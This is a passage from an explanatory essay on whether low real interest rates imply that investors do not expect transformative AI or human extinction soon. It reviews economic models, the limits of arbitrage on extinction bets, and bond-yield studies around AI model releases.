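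The first step of the argument has also become narrower. According to the original post, transformative AI would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". The later versions keep that claim for extinction but not for growth, because growth might not raise rates if, for example, new products keep extra money useful.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that new products have historically slowed, but not stopped, the fall in the value of extra money as people get richer. Most investors who expected an AI boom would therefore still expect to need extra money less. If that is right, investors' beliefs can't be calculated from interest rates alone, but low rates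 remain some evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

### Believe the market or bet against it

Someone who accepts the theory and still expects transformative AI soon must think the bond market is wrong. Chow and colleagues say such a person should bet that real rates will rise, or borrow while rates are low. They lean towards believing the market, because a mistake this large would let other investors make a great deal of money.

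They estimated how much value US government bonds would lose if long-term rates rose by 3 percentage points, as the model predicts on Cotra's dates. A bond's price would fall by about 3% for each year of its duration. Private investors held about $17 trillion of this debt with an average duration of about four years, so it would lose 12% of its value, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with over ten years to run account for slightly more than half of that sensitivity to interest rates. Counting only those bonds and rounding down gives $1 trillion.

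Bondholders would lose this amount, and a trader could earn all of it only by betting against every long-dated Treasury bond in private hands. Even a thousandth of it would be $1 billion, which is presumably enough to interest a hedge fund. But the sum depends on the 3-point rise. With a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the same calculation gives about $0.4 trillion. Traders would also collect only if other investors changed their minds while there was still time to spend the winnings, a risk that Chow and colleagues mention.

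An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) takes the first option. It makes the same inference from interest rates and adds that if investors expected transformative AI, shares in companies it could replace should also have fallen and shares in companies that own or supply it should have risen.

### Testing two things at once

Readers need not either believe the market or bet against it, because the theory of interest rates could be wrong. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, known as Fama's joint-hypothesis problem, in their post.

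The argument can allow for doubts about whether investors would foresee transformative AI and whether their expectations would raise interest rates. Suppose that before checking bond yields you think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. You are 70% confident that investors would foresee it if it were coming, and 70% confident that rates would be visibly high if they did. If transformative AI is coming, there is then a 49% chance that rates are high and a 51% chance that they are low. If it isn't coming, assume that rates are certain to be low. Finding that rates are low should then reduce your 50% to 0.51 / (0.51 + 1), or about 34%. If you were 90% confident on both points, it should fall to about 16%.

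The British bond is a reason not to take the theory literally. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real yield of −2.4% only if people expect their spending to shrink by about 3.4% a year for fifty years, a fall of more than 80%. The buyers surely didn't expect that. Something else was holding the yield down by several percentage points, and it could have hidden the effect of considerable optimism or fear about AI.

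Economists also disagree about how much a boom would raise rates. If expected growth went from 2% to 7% with no uncertainty, the real rate would rise by 5 percentage points under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a model in which people are equally keen to smooth their spending and long-term growth also averages about 7%, but is very risky. In that model, the rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point. If investors think as this model assumes, they could expect such a boom and the bond market would hardly move.

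Even ordinary movements in interest rates are hard to explain afterwards. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) could not account for the rise of roughly one point since 2020 in the natural rate, the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, and called it a puzzle. These difficulties do little to weaken the case against the shortest timelines, for which the model predicts rates 6 or 13 points higher. But they make it hard to tell from long-term yields whether investors see a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI within a generation.

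### Halperin's position in 2026

Halperin restated the argument in March 2026 in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The thirty-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said it was far below the rate he would expect if investors believed "what the people in San Francisco believe".

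The 2.75% rate fits the 2023 model in two ways. It is almost exactly the 2.8% that the model gives when nobody expects transformative AI. But Chow and colleagues advised readers to look at differences instead of levels, and 2.75% is 1.15 points above the rate at the end of 2022, about the rise the model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explain the rise in rates since the pandemic. He may well be right, but the model gives no reason to prefer his explanation.

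His claim in 2026 was more modest than the post's. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought that markets did not put a high probability on transformative AI even over thirty to fifty years. In the interview he said that markets don't foresee it in the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20". He also said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding for the United States but hard to detect from interest rates. He thinks that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing rates up, which could happen even if no investor expected 30% growth.

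Halperin thinks 30% growth is possible. He thinks growth could accelerate rapidly in the long run if AI automates nearly all human work, but finds it plausible that the next few years will look more like the boom of the late 1990s. He acknowledges that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, in the belief that something like another industrial revolution will come much sooner.

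## Economic models in which AI lowers interest rates or moves them for other reasons

The Ramsey rule ties the interest rate to growth in people's own spending. Chow and colleagues could use the growth of the whole economy instead because they assumed that an AI boom would enrich everyone alike. But AI might instead replace workers and enrich the people who own it. Several economists have modeled how savers would respond if they expected this. Interest rates rise far above the 2023 estimates in some of these models and fall in others.

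### A race to own capital

The highest rates come from Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In this model, AI takes over every job on the day it arrives, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of those wages depends on how much capital it owns that day:

share = (own capital / average capital)^λ

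If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of the wages. People are then as well placed as if they had kept their jobs, and the model becomes the 2023 model without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more of the wages than average.

This gives people a reason to own capital beyond the profit it earns. Suppose the average household has $100,000 of capital and future wages worth $400,000 today, and there is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year. With λ at 1, a household that buys an extra $1,000 of capital would get an extra 1% of the wages, or $4,000, if AI came. A 2% chance of $4,000 is worth $80, which is 8% of the money invested. If capital earns 3% in profit, owning it is worth about 11% a year in total. (This ignores the fact that a dollar matters less to people once they are rich.)

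In this model, bonds give their owners no claim on the wages. If the interest rate were 3%, everyone would try to borrow to buy capital and nobody would lend. The rate has to rise to about 11% before people are willing to hold bonds.

Maresca used two sets of arrival dates, one based on Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The Metaculus forecasts gave a higher probability of arrival in the next few years.

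| How households share AI's wages | 1-year rate (Cotra) | 30-year rate (Cotra) | 1-year rate (Metaculus) | 30-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to capital (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Mostly to the richest (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

If λ is about 1, a thirty-year real rate of 2.75% is much stronger evidence against early transformative AI than Chow and colleagues thought. But the model has the implausible implication that households start by saving around 80% of output, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". With λ at 0, they would instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later. The extra saving gives no household an advantage over the others, because they all start equally rich and save the same amount.

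The high interest rate also depends on the assumption that bonds don't count when AI arrives, but a real household might sell its bonds and buy capital when AI looked close. If bonds counted as much as capital, people would hold them without a higher rate, and the interest rate would equal the profit rate on capital. In the model, that profit rate falls as people save more and capital becomes plentiful, so the same race could lower interest rates.

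### Savers who cannot buy into AI

Maresca reached the opposite result in a second model in 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay on average over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall a little at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

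Workers fear for their wages in both models, but their investment options differ. Everyone in the 2025 model can buy capital, so people bid for it and bonds must offer higher returns to attract buyers. In the 2026 model, people who live on wages cannot invest in risky capital, so they put their money in safe assets "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as Maresca writes in a passage quoted in the Blockworks financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*. Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities" and does not regard the later result as a correction of the earlier one.

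An economy of two households shows how average income can rise while a bond yield falls. An owner and a worker each spend $50,000 a year. If both expect 2% growth, and ρ is 1% and σ is 1 as before, the interest rate is 3%. Then they learn that in ten years AI will have raised the owner's income to $150,000 and cut the worker's to $40,000. Average income will grow 6.6% a year, from $50,000 to $95,000, and the Ramsey rule applied to the average gives an interest rate of 7.7%.

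The worker, however, expects to be poorer and badly wants to have money in ten years. She would buy a ten-year bond at any yield above −1.2%, while the owner would need a yield of at least 12.7%. If the only bonds are a small number issued by the government, the worker buys them all and bids the yield down to −1.2%. The yield has dropped by about 4 percentage points even though expected growth has more than tripled.

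But at that yield the owner would want to borrow so he could spend some of his future wealth now, and the worker would be glad to lend to him. If nothing stops them, they trade until the rate reaches 7.7%, exactly what the Ramsey rule gives for the average. So inequality lowers the interest rate only if something also limits borrowing by the people who expect to get rich, such as lenders who won't accept uncertain AI profits as security, or the owners' own fear that the profits won't come. The same goes for Maresca's 2026 result. With a safe rate near zero and an equity premium above 20%, borrowing to buy shares would be very profitable on average, so owners must be unable or unwilling to do it on a large scale.

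### Whose expectations set the yield

Chow and colleagues reply to the objection about inequality that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices. This is true in the two-household economy when people can borrow freely. If the owner starts with three-quarters of all spending instead of half, and his spending still triples while the worker's still falls by a fifth, the interest rate is 10.5% instead of 7.7%.

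Wealth matters even if the owners can't borrow. Workers' fears set the yield only if workers can afford all the safe bonds, because an owner with bonds left would rather sell them than accept a low return. US government debt alone has a market value of about $32 trillion. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, used tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace households' savings through the financial system, and found that saving by the richest 1% had surged since the 1980s and become a major source of demand for safe assets. The richest 1% also own many shares, so if they were confident that AI was about to make them several times richer, they would have good reason to sell their bonds and spend the money.

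The economist Scott Sumner also finds the assumptions about income in these models implausible. But rich people aren't necessarily in the position of the owner in the example. A wealthy lawyer may fear for her income, and in *Hedging the Singularity* investors fear displacement partly because they cannot buy shares in private AI companies. PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, thinks the gains from AI will be narrower than those of the late 1990s, when new technology raised incomes widely. If most wealthy investors agree, weighting by wealth doesn't make the 2023 argument work.

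### Gains that go to people who save

Interest rates could also fall without anyone expecting to lose. In the model in Caballero's *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income.

Suppose the economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and save 5%, while owners get $40 and save 30%. Total saving is $15. AI then raises output to $130, with $62 going to workers and $68 to owners. Workers earn slightly more, but total saving rises from 15% of output to 18%, or $23.50. Unless businesses want to borrow all the extra money, savers have to accept a lower return on it. Lower returns support high share prices, which encourage companies to invest more in AI, and that investment shifts still more income to owners.

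Caballero expects the interest rate to rise before it falls. Optimism about AI makes companies want to invest immediately. Their owners have to put off spending to pay for this, so they demand a higher return. The rate ends up lower only if the boom lasts long enough for companies to build most of the capital. The yield on a long bond is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over its life. If they expected rates to be 2 points higher for five years and then 1 point lower for twenty-five, the five-year yield would rise by 2 points and the thirty-year yield would fall by half a point.

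Automation may also reduce demand by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. The economy may then go into a slump even though it can produce more. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) show that a central bank could turn this slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, which normally means cutting interest rates. Investors who expected those cuts would accept lower yields on bonds.

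Business borrowing also affects interest rates. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin gave a Meta bond of about $27 billion as an example of borrowing that is probably already pushing rates up. He understood it to be the largest ever issued by a company with a good credit rating. But good news about a technology can also make companies wait to invest, since better machines may soon make an expensive new building obsolete. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2007 paper by Raj Chetty in which such delays reduce investment and lower interest rates.

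### Safer government debt

All of these models treat US government bonds as perfectly safe. Hanno Lustig, a finance professor, disputes this in *America's Risky Debt* (2026). He argues that investors sell these bonds when the government's finances worsen, and that they now pay a smaller premium than before for the bonds' supposed safety. If he is right, part of the yield compensates investors for the risk that the government will not repay in full or will let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. News that reduced this risk would lower yields.

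Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think progress in AI is such news. Faster economic growth raises tax revenue but doesn't raise most government spending. They cite the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a tenth of a percentage point less productivity growth each year for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care for the old, by only $43 billion. Faster growth would therefore leave much more money for bondholders. They calculate that an extra tenth of a point would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and an extra half point would add $6.5 trillion. With the extra half point, debt would reach about 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

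Kung and colleagues allow for the Ramsey rule by letting the real interest rate rise by a full point for each extra point of growth, which roughly halves the gain, from $2.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion in the smaller scenario. They think greater safety outweighs the higher rate. The size of the effect on yields is less clear, because they put it at 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The smaller scenario raises the value of the debt by 4%, which corresponds to 101 basis points if the debt's average duration is four years and 70 if it is nearly six.

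Sumner quotes Halperin's objection that the US has to replace its debt every six years or so, and would have to pay the higher interest rates that come with faster growth. Kung and colleagues already allow for this, but they assume that rates rise only one-for-one with growth. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 2, rates rise two points for each point of growth, which would cancel nearly all of the gain.

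Politicians might also give the money away. Kung and colleagues recall that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, adds that AI could strain public finances in other ways, for example by lengthening lives, which would raise the cost of pensions, and by shifting income from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Maresca's and Caballero's models start from that shift, and the more important it is, the weaker the case that AI makes the debt safer.

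If AI news made investors less worried that the US government would default, insurance against its default should have become cheaper around the release of new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of that. AI news may still have reduced investors' fear of inflation, which such insurance doesn't cover.

The argument applies best to modest growth. Once investors consider the debt completely safe, more growth can't make it safer, but it continues to raise the rate at which people are willing to lend (the Ramsey effect). At 30% growth, the Ramsey effect would easily outweigh the effect of safer debt, and interest rates would rise unless one of the other models is also right.

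### More than one kind of growth

An objection to the Ramsey rule that appeared on Marginal Revolution came from the economics writer Nicholas Decker. He argued that growth brings better and newer things to buy as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy something much better in 2050 than it does now, people may want to save more for 2050, and interest rates could fall as AI approaches.

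To see what this does to the formula, suppose people divide their spending equally among all the goods that exist and care less about each one the more they have of it. The value of an extra dollar then depends on how much they spend per good. If the number of goods grows at a rate n, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σ(g − n).

With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 30%, the real interest rate falls from 31% to 16% if the number of goods grows by 15% a year, and to 1% if it grows by 30%. In that last case, an investor could expect AI to bring 30% growth and still accept a yield below today's.

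Decker's example is the television, which has become both cheaper and much better. But better versions of existing goods don't necessarily make an extra dollar more valuable. If everything people buy becomes twice as good, an extra dollar brings twice as much of what they want. They already have twice as much of it, though, so if σ is 1 they value each addition half as much, and the two effects cancel. An extra dollar becomes more valuable only if σ is below 1 or AI creates new kinds of goods.

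Longer life is probably the best candidate for a product that would keep extra money valuable. In the discussion under Decker's post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a commenter who doubted that new products could stop the fall in the value of extra money agreed that longer lives might even reverse it. Someone who expected to be able to buy another fifty years of life in 2045 would have a strong reason to save until then. If the treatment were cheap, though, they would need to save little for it.

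### What changes if people fear extinction

These objections apply to people who live through AI's effects on the economy. People may save in case they lose their jobs or to buy new medicines, but neither motive is a reason to make a loan that comes due after human extinction. The models therefore give reason to doubt that a boom must raise real rates, but not that a risk of extinction raises them. Maresca's 2025 model leaves out extinction. Including it would weaken the race for capital, because people can't benefit from a share of AI's wages after they die.

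Fears of losing income to AI make extinction fears harder to find in bond yields, because the same investor can have both. Suppose the worker in the two-household economy, who accepts a yield of −1.2% because she expects AI to cut her income, also comes to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within the ten years. She now requires a yield of about −0.2%. Her fear of extinction has added the full point that the theory predicts, but the yield is still more than 3 points below where it stood before anyone worried about AI. Reversing the fall would take a much greater fear, such as a 50% chance of extinction, at which she would require about 5.9%.

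## Nobody can collect on extinction: the limits to arbitrage

In the models so far, yields move because large parts of the population change how much they save. Chow and colleagues also rely on arbitrage, a quicker process in which a few well-informed investors notice that a price is wrong and trade against it. Their trades push the price towards the right level long before most savers have thought about the matter. The main reply to the 2023 argument is that arbitrage fails when the event is everyone's death, because an investor who is right never collects.

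In a comment on the post by Chow and colleagues, Yudkowsky argued that even if an infallible source told you that everyone would be dead in 2030, you couldn't make money in the bond market. You would be foolish to go on saving for retirement, but there would be no day on which other investors admitted their mistake and you took their money. Whether he is right depends on how you try to profit. You could hold a bet until the event, close it before the event, or borrow money that you expect never to repay.

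### Holding the bet until the event

A trader who thinks a bond is too expensive can short it. She borrows the bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, she keeps the difference.

Suppose a trader shorts a thirty-year inflation-linked bond because she expects extinction, and then waits. If humanity survives, the government pays the bond in full and she owes the lender every payment. Extinction would cancel her debt, but she would have no use for the money. Her broker will usually hold the cash from the sale as security, so she can't spend it in the meantime.

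Investors who doubted American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis were in a better position. They bought insurance against default, which paid out when homeowners stopped paying, whatever anyone thought about house prices. Yudkowsky pointed out that even these traders had too little money to move the wider market before the crisis arrived.

A trader who expects an AI boom can also collect, because interest rates would rise and she would be alive to close her position. But the winnings would be worth little to her. If σ is 1 and everyone, including her, spends 40 times as much as today, winning $1 million would please her about as much as winning $25,000 would now. At even odds, she would need to win $40 for every dollar she risked. With σ at the lower estimate of 0.53, she would still need about $7. A short position can't offer that, because it can never gain more than the price of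 the bond, and years of holding costs can easily use up a third of that price.

### Closing the bet before the event

The trader can still profit in time to enjoy the money if other investors come round to her view and sell their bonds early enough. Trevor Chow, who posts on the forum as tmychow, wrote in a comment that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less or borrow more, but should short government bonds only if they also think that investors will realise it is coming "a meaningful amount of time" before it arrives.

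Yudkowsky thought this would probably never happen. People rarely agree about what will happen in two to four years, and the trader needs most of the market to agree, not just a few perceptive people. An investor who half believes in the danger may not sell either, because he doesn't expect ordinary savers to change their habits and so sees no profit in it.

A late awakening can still give some traders a reason to trade early, though. If everyone knew that savers would start to sell bonds a month before the end, some traders would short bonds two months before it and others three months before, so yields would start to rise earlier. How much earlier would depend on how much traders valued winnings that they had only weeks to spend.

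One of Chow and colleagues' two answers to the objection was that it "proves too much", because every trade against a wrong price needs the price to move towards the right one eventually. That answer is too strong. When a company's shares are overpriced, poor profits will eventually show it, and the owners will lose money even if they remain optimistic. But a trader who shorts bonds because they expect extinction can profit only if other people change their minds.

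Their better answer is that a short position fails only if a catastrophe arrives suddenly and investors are also very slow to notice the danger. One commenter thought AI would more likely cause faster growth, or smaller disasters such as AI-assisted terrorism, before any sudden takeover. Investors could then react to these events, and yields would probably rise while there was still time to profit.

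The trade can be poor even if the catastrophe doesn't come overnight. Another commenter imagined that AI is about ten years away and that the world realises this only one to three years beforehand. The trader would then have to hold her position for seven to nine years, which is expensive.

### What the suggested trade earns

Chow and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US government bonds and had a duration of 20. They also listed funds that do the shorting for investors, including one that triples the bet. They estimated that this fund would return 162% if yields rose by 3 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, it would lose about 54% if yields fell by one point.

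Suppose someone shorted $10,000 of LTPZ at the end of 2022, when the long-term real yield was 1.6%. By March 2026 the yield was 2.75%. If it reaches 3% after four years, it will have risen by 1.4 points, and the duration rule gives a fall of 1.4 × 20 = 28% in the fund's price, or a gain of $2,800. The rule exaggerates a little for changes this large. For example, a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would fall by 24%.

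Her costs reduce that gain. She owes the lender everything the fund's bonds earn, which averages about 2.3% a year above inflation while the yield climbs from 1.6% to 3%. If her cash earns 1% above inflation with the broker, she loses 1.3% a year. She also pays a fee to borrow the shares, and if that fee is 3%, her total cost is 4.3% a year, or about 17% over four years. That leaves a profit of between $700 and $1,100. If the same rise took seven years, the costs would wipe out the gain.

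With costs like these, someone could be certain of extinction and still sensibly refuse the trade. Suppose she expects to hold the position for eight years, which costs about 34% of its value. If investors then come to share her view and yields rise by 3 points, she gains 44% to 60%, depending on whether the gain is calculated from the exact price or the duration rule. To break even on average, she needs a 57% to 78% chance that investors change their minds in time. If a panic raised yields by 13 points, the fund would lose about 90% of its value, and she would need only a 37% chance.

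A profit on this trade wouldn't show that she was right about AI. Someone who shorted the same fund because he expected stubborn inflation or heavy government borrowing would have made as much money. Anyone who attributes most of the rise in 2022 to inflation, war and monetary policy has to rule out those causes before counting a smaller rise afterwards as a success for an AI forecast. A loss wouldn't prove much either, because her position would lose value if investors stayed calm until the last week, even if she were right.

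### Borrowing and never repaying

The benefit of borrowing doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Chow and colleagues stress that someone who spends a loan now has already had the benefit, whether or not yields rise before extinction. A sudden catastrophe that ruins a short seller doesn't take that benefit away.

A thirty-year loan of $100,000 at 6% costs about $7,270 a year. A borrower who is sure that the world will survive expects to pay back about $218,000 in total. One who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction every year expects to pay about $63,000, because she will probably be dead before most of the payments fall due. The loan is a good deal for her if she has something worth buying now.

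Such a loan is hard to get. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody will give you an unsecured loan to spend as you like if most of the money is due more than fifteen years later, because most people who wanted one would default. Student loans come closest, but you have to spend them on education. A homeowner can borrow against her house, but only up to its value. She is spending her own wealth early, and if the world survives she will have less to live on.

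This also explains why borrowers don't correct prices as successful traders do. An investor who keeps being right usually gets richer and attracts clients, so he can trade more each year. But a borrower who is right about extinction gets poorer each year until it happens.

Chow and colleagues thought that charities were the best candidates to borrow, since they could spend the money on AI safety work. They called this "impatient philanthropy", reversing the economist Philip Trammell's argument that donors who care equally about all future people should often invest their money for a long time before giving it away. A foundation might find uses for hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a household quickly runs out of things it badly wants to buy. But a foundation can act on its beliefs without borrowing, by giving its endowment away faster, and even a billion dollars is tiny in a bond market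 worth about $32 trillion.

### How far a minority can move the yield

Suppose 100 households each receive $100,000 a year for fifty years. With σ equal to 1, no impatience and no growth, the interest rate is 0% and every household spends what it receives. Growth would raise the rate by the same amount in each case below. Then two of the households, which together hold 2% of the wealth, come to expect a 10% chance of extinction every year. The other 98 still expect none. If all 100 expected this 10% chance, the interest rate would be about 11%.

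In the first case, the two worried households can borrow as much as they like. They want to spend about a tenth of their wealth in the first year instead of a fiftieth, and end up spending $465,000 each. The economy still produces only $10 million, so the others must each cut their spending from $100,000 to about $92,500, which they will do only if they earn interest. The one-year rate rises to 0.9% and the thirty-year yield to 0.31%.

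The two households put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 96% and the others put it at zero, so the average, weighted by wealth, is about 2%. Someone who assumed that all investors shared one belief would infer a 9% chance from this yield. With free borrowing, the minority has more influence than its wealth suggests because it is more eager to trade. If it held 20% of the wealth, it would raise the thirty-year yield by 2.5 percentage points.

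But to reach even 0.31%, each worried household has to build up a debt of more than $2 million over about sixteen years, secured only by its future income, and no bank would lend on those terms. If the world survived, the household would be living on about $22,000 a year by year thirty.

Suppose instead that nobody can borrow against future wages, and that each household gets $90,000 of its income from wages and $10,000 from savings worth $500,000. To spend more now, the two worried households can only sell their savings to the others. They spend about $210,000 each in the first year and run out of savings within a decade. The others barely have to cut their spending, and the thirty-year yield rises by about 0.08 percentage points, a change that ordinary news can cause in a day. If the two worried households had no savings, the yield wouldn't move at all.

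Real bond markets are just as hard to move. If 100,000 households each sold $1 million of US government bonds to spend the money before they expected to die, they would sell about 0.3% of the total. Low yields are therefore compatible with a minority that expects extinction and has already changed its spending, but much harder to reconcile with the same belief among people who hold a fifth of the world's wealth.

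### Trading with other people's money

Professional investors can bet far more than their own savings, so a few of them might do what 100,000 households couldn't. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why they often don't. The people who know enough to spot a wrong price mostly trade with clients' money, and the clients can't easily tell whether a loss comes from bad luck or bad judgement.

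Even a nearly riskless trade can require more cash when prices move against the trader. "The Limits of Arbitrage" gives an example in which the same German bond contract sells for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, he must hand over another 5,000 marks immediately, even though the wider gap makes the trade more attractive. If he can't find the money, he has to close the trade at a loss.

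Clients make this worse by withdrawing money after losses. Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example in which an asset is certain to be worth $1 in the end, but pessimistic investors are selling it. Specialists invest all the client money they have, 20 cents for each unit of the asset, and the price settles at 90 cents. If the pessimism deepens, the specialists lose money and some clients withdraw. The specialists' funds shrink to about 16 cents per unit, they have to sell part of what they hold, and the price drops to 76 cents. Anyone who bought then and held to the end would be sure of a 31% gain. If the clients had replaced the losses instead, the price would have fallen only to 80 cents.

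Those specialists at least know that the asset will soon be worth $1, but a fund that shorts bonds because of AI doesn't know when its bet will pay off. If real yields fell by one point in the first year, a fund like LTPZ would gain about 20% and the short seller would lose that much. The manager would have to tell clients that the reason for the trade was still sound and that they might have to wait ten years. Shleifer and Vishny expected professionals to avoid bets that take this long to resolve. They noted that shares that look cheap compared with a company's assets had only about a 60% chance of beating the market over one year, but did so much more reliably over five. Managers whose reputations depend on the next year or two may not wait that long. The incentives are worse for bets on extinction because, in Yudkowsky's account, a trader who is wrong is embarrassed and loses his job,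 while one who is right dies before he can be paid.

Chow and colleagues answered that government bond markets are among the most liquid and best-functioning markets ever to exist. Shleifer and Vishny's view that arbitrageurs prefer bonds to shares partly supports them. They reasoned that a bond's payments are almost certain, so a trader can work out what one bond should cost compared with another. If a 29-year bond is too cheap compared with a 30-year one, traders will quickly correct the price. But this doesn't help them judge whether all long-term yields are 3 points too low, because there is no similar asset to compare them with.

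Many of the largest buyers of long-term bonds aren't trying to forecast anything. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys the theory of how constraints on traders affect prices. Some models of this kind divide the bond market into investors who want a particular maturity, almost regardless of its yield, and traders who will hold any maturity but dislike risk. If the first group buys more long-term bonds, the traders don't fully offset the purchases, so the yield falls even though nobody's forecast has changed.

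Pension funds are the standard example. Suppose a fund owes its members $100 million, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. At a real yield of 1.6%, bonds that cover this cost about $62 million. A manager who privately sees a 10% chance of extinction by then might think the bonds worth only $56 million. But if she waits for that price and the world survives, she may have to explain why the fund can't pay its pensions. If she buys at $62 million and the world ends, she won't have to answer for overpaying. Her job therefore makes her behave as though the risk were zero. A commenter on the post said it would be very surprising, and perhaps borderline illegal, for a pension fund to ignore payments due after 2045 because the world would probably have ended. Such demand may have helped push the yield on the fifty-year British bond so far below zero.

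### Whether traders have thought about it

Another commenter on the 2023 post made a more basic objection. Share prices are useful forecasts because many people think hard about which companies will succeed, and those who do it well end up managing more money. The commenter wrote that the internal messages of trading firms would contain no discussion of how transformative AI might affect interest rates. If that is right, bond prices contain no forecast of AI.

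A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed the main claim, writing that nobody in those markets discussed the idea that AI would greatly increase growth. Others asked about Jane Street, a trading firm where plenty of people read the websites hosting the argument, and were told that the firm doesn't use its own money for multi-year bets on interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's companion post about share prices argued that fund managers are paid to choose between investments, and that no client pays them to work out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending and then advise the client to stop investing and spend the money.

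Chow and colleagues replied that some prominent investors were thinking about AI in these terms. Cathie Wood, who runs an investment firm, expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to between 30% and 50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund, partly on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047. Both had heard of the idea, but they put their money into technology companies, and a person who buys shares because of AI may never trade thirty-year government bonds.

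Defenders of the post also argued that it makes no difference whether traders reject the idea or have never considered it, because someone who noticed the oversight could make a fortune. This argument holds only if that person can collect, so it faces all the problems above. It is stronger for an AI boom that builds gradually than for a sudden extinction.

This distinction strongly affects how much anyone should learn from low yields. In the earlier example, low rates cut a 50% estimate to 34% for someone who was 70% confident that investors would foresee transformative AI. For someone only 10% confident, the same rates would cut it only to 48%.

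The hedge fund trader went further and said that bond markets wouldn't reflect a boom even if traders came to expect one, because they don't price in events more than one or two years away. A terrorist attack, a pandemic or a war could ruin the bet before it paid off. It's plausible that traders have short horizons, but the claim can't be literally true, since Chow and colleagues later found that ten-year real rates tend to rise when forecasters raise their ten-year growth forecasts. The trader also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to reverse any rise in yields caused by traders anticipating AI. Higher yields would discourage borrowing and slow the economy, so the Fed would cut its rate and buy bonds until yields came down. The Fed might well do that if speculators alone had pushed yields up. But if millions of people were borrowing and spending more because they expected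 to be rich, lower rates would add to inflation, and the Fed would have to raise them instead.

All these comments date from early 2023, and investors have paid far more attention to AI since then. Andrews and Farboodi found large movements in long-term yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that at least some traders of long-term bonds were thinking about AI. But the views that PIMCO and Kung and colleagues have published concern an AI boom, not extinction. Bond investors may now have fairly definite views about a boom but none about extinction.

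## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

If bond investors think about AI, news about it should move yields, and the launch of a more capable model is an obvious source of news. Andrews and Farboodi tested this in a study they first posted in July 2025 and have since revised. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the companies that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

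### Measuring the effect of a release

Yields change every day for many reasons, so the change around a single release shows very little about its effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and nobody could separate the effects of these events using that week's yields alone. Across 30 releases, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down, so its effects should mostly cancel out in the average.

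Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for 30 trading days (about six weeks) before and after a release, then repeated the analysis using 15 days instead. They started before the release because some outsiders see models early. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

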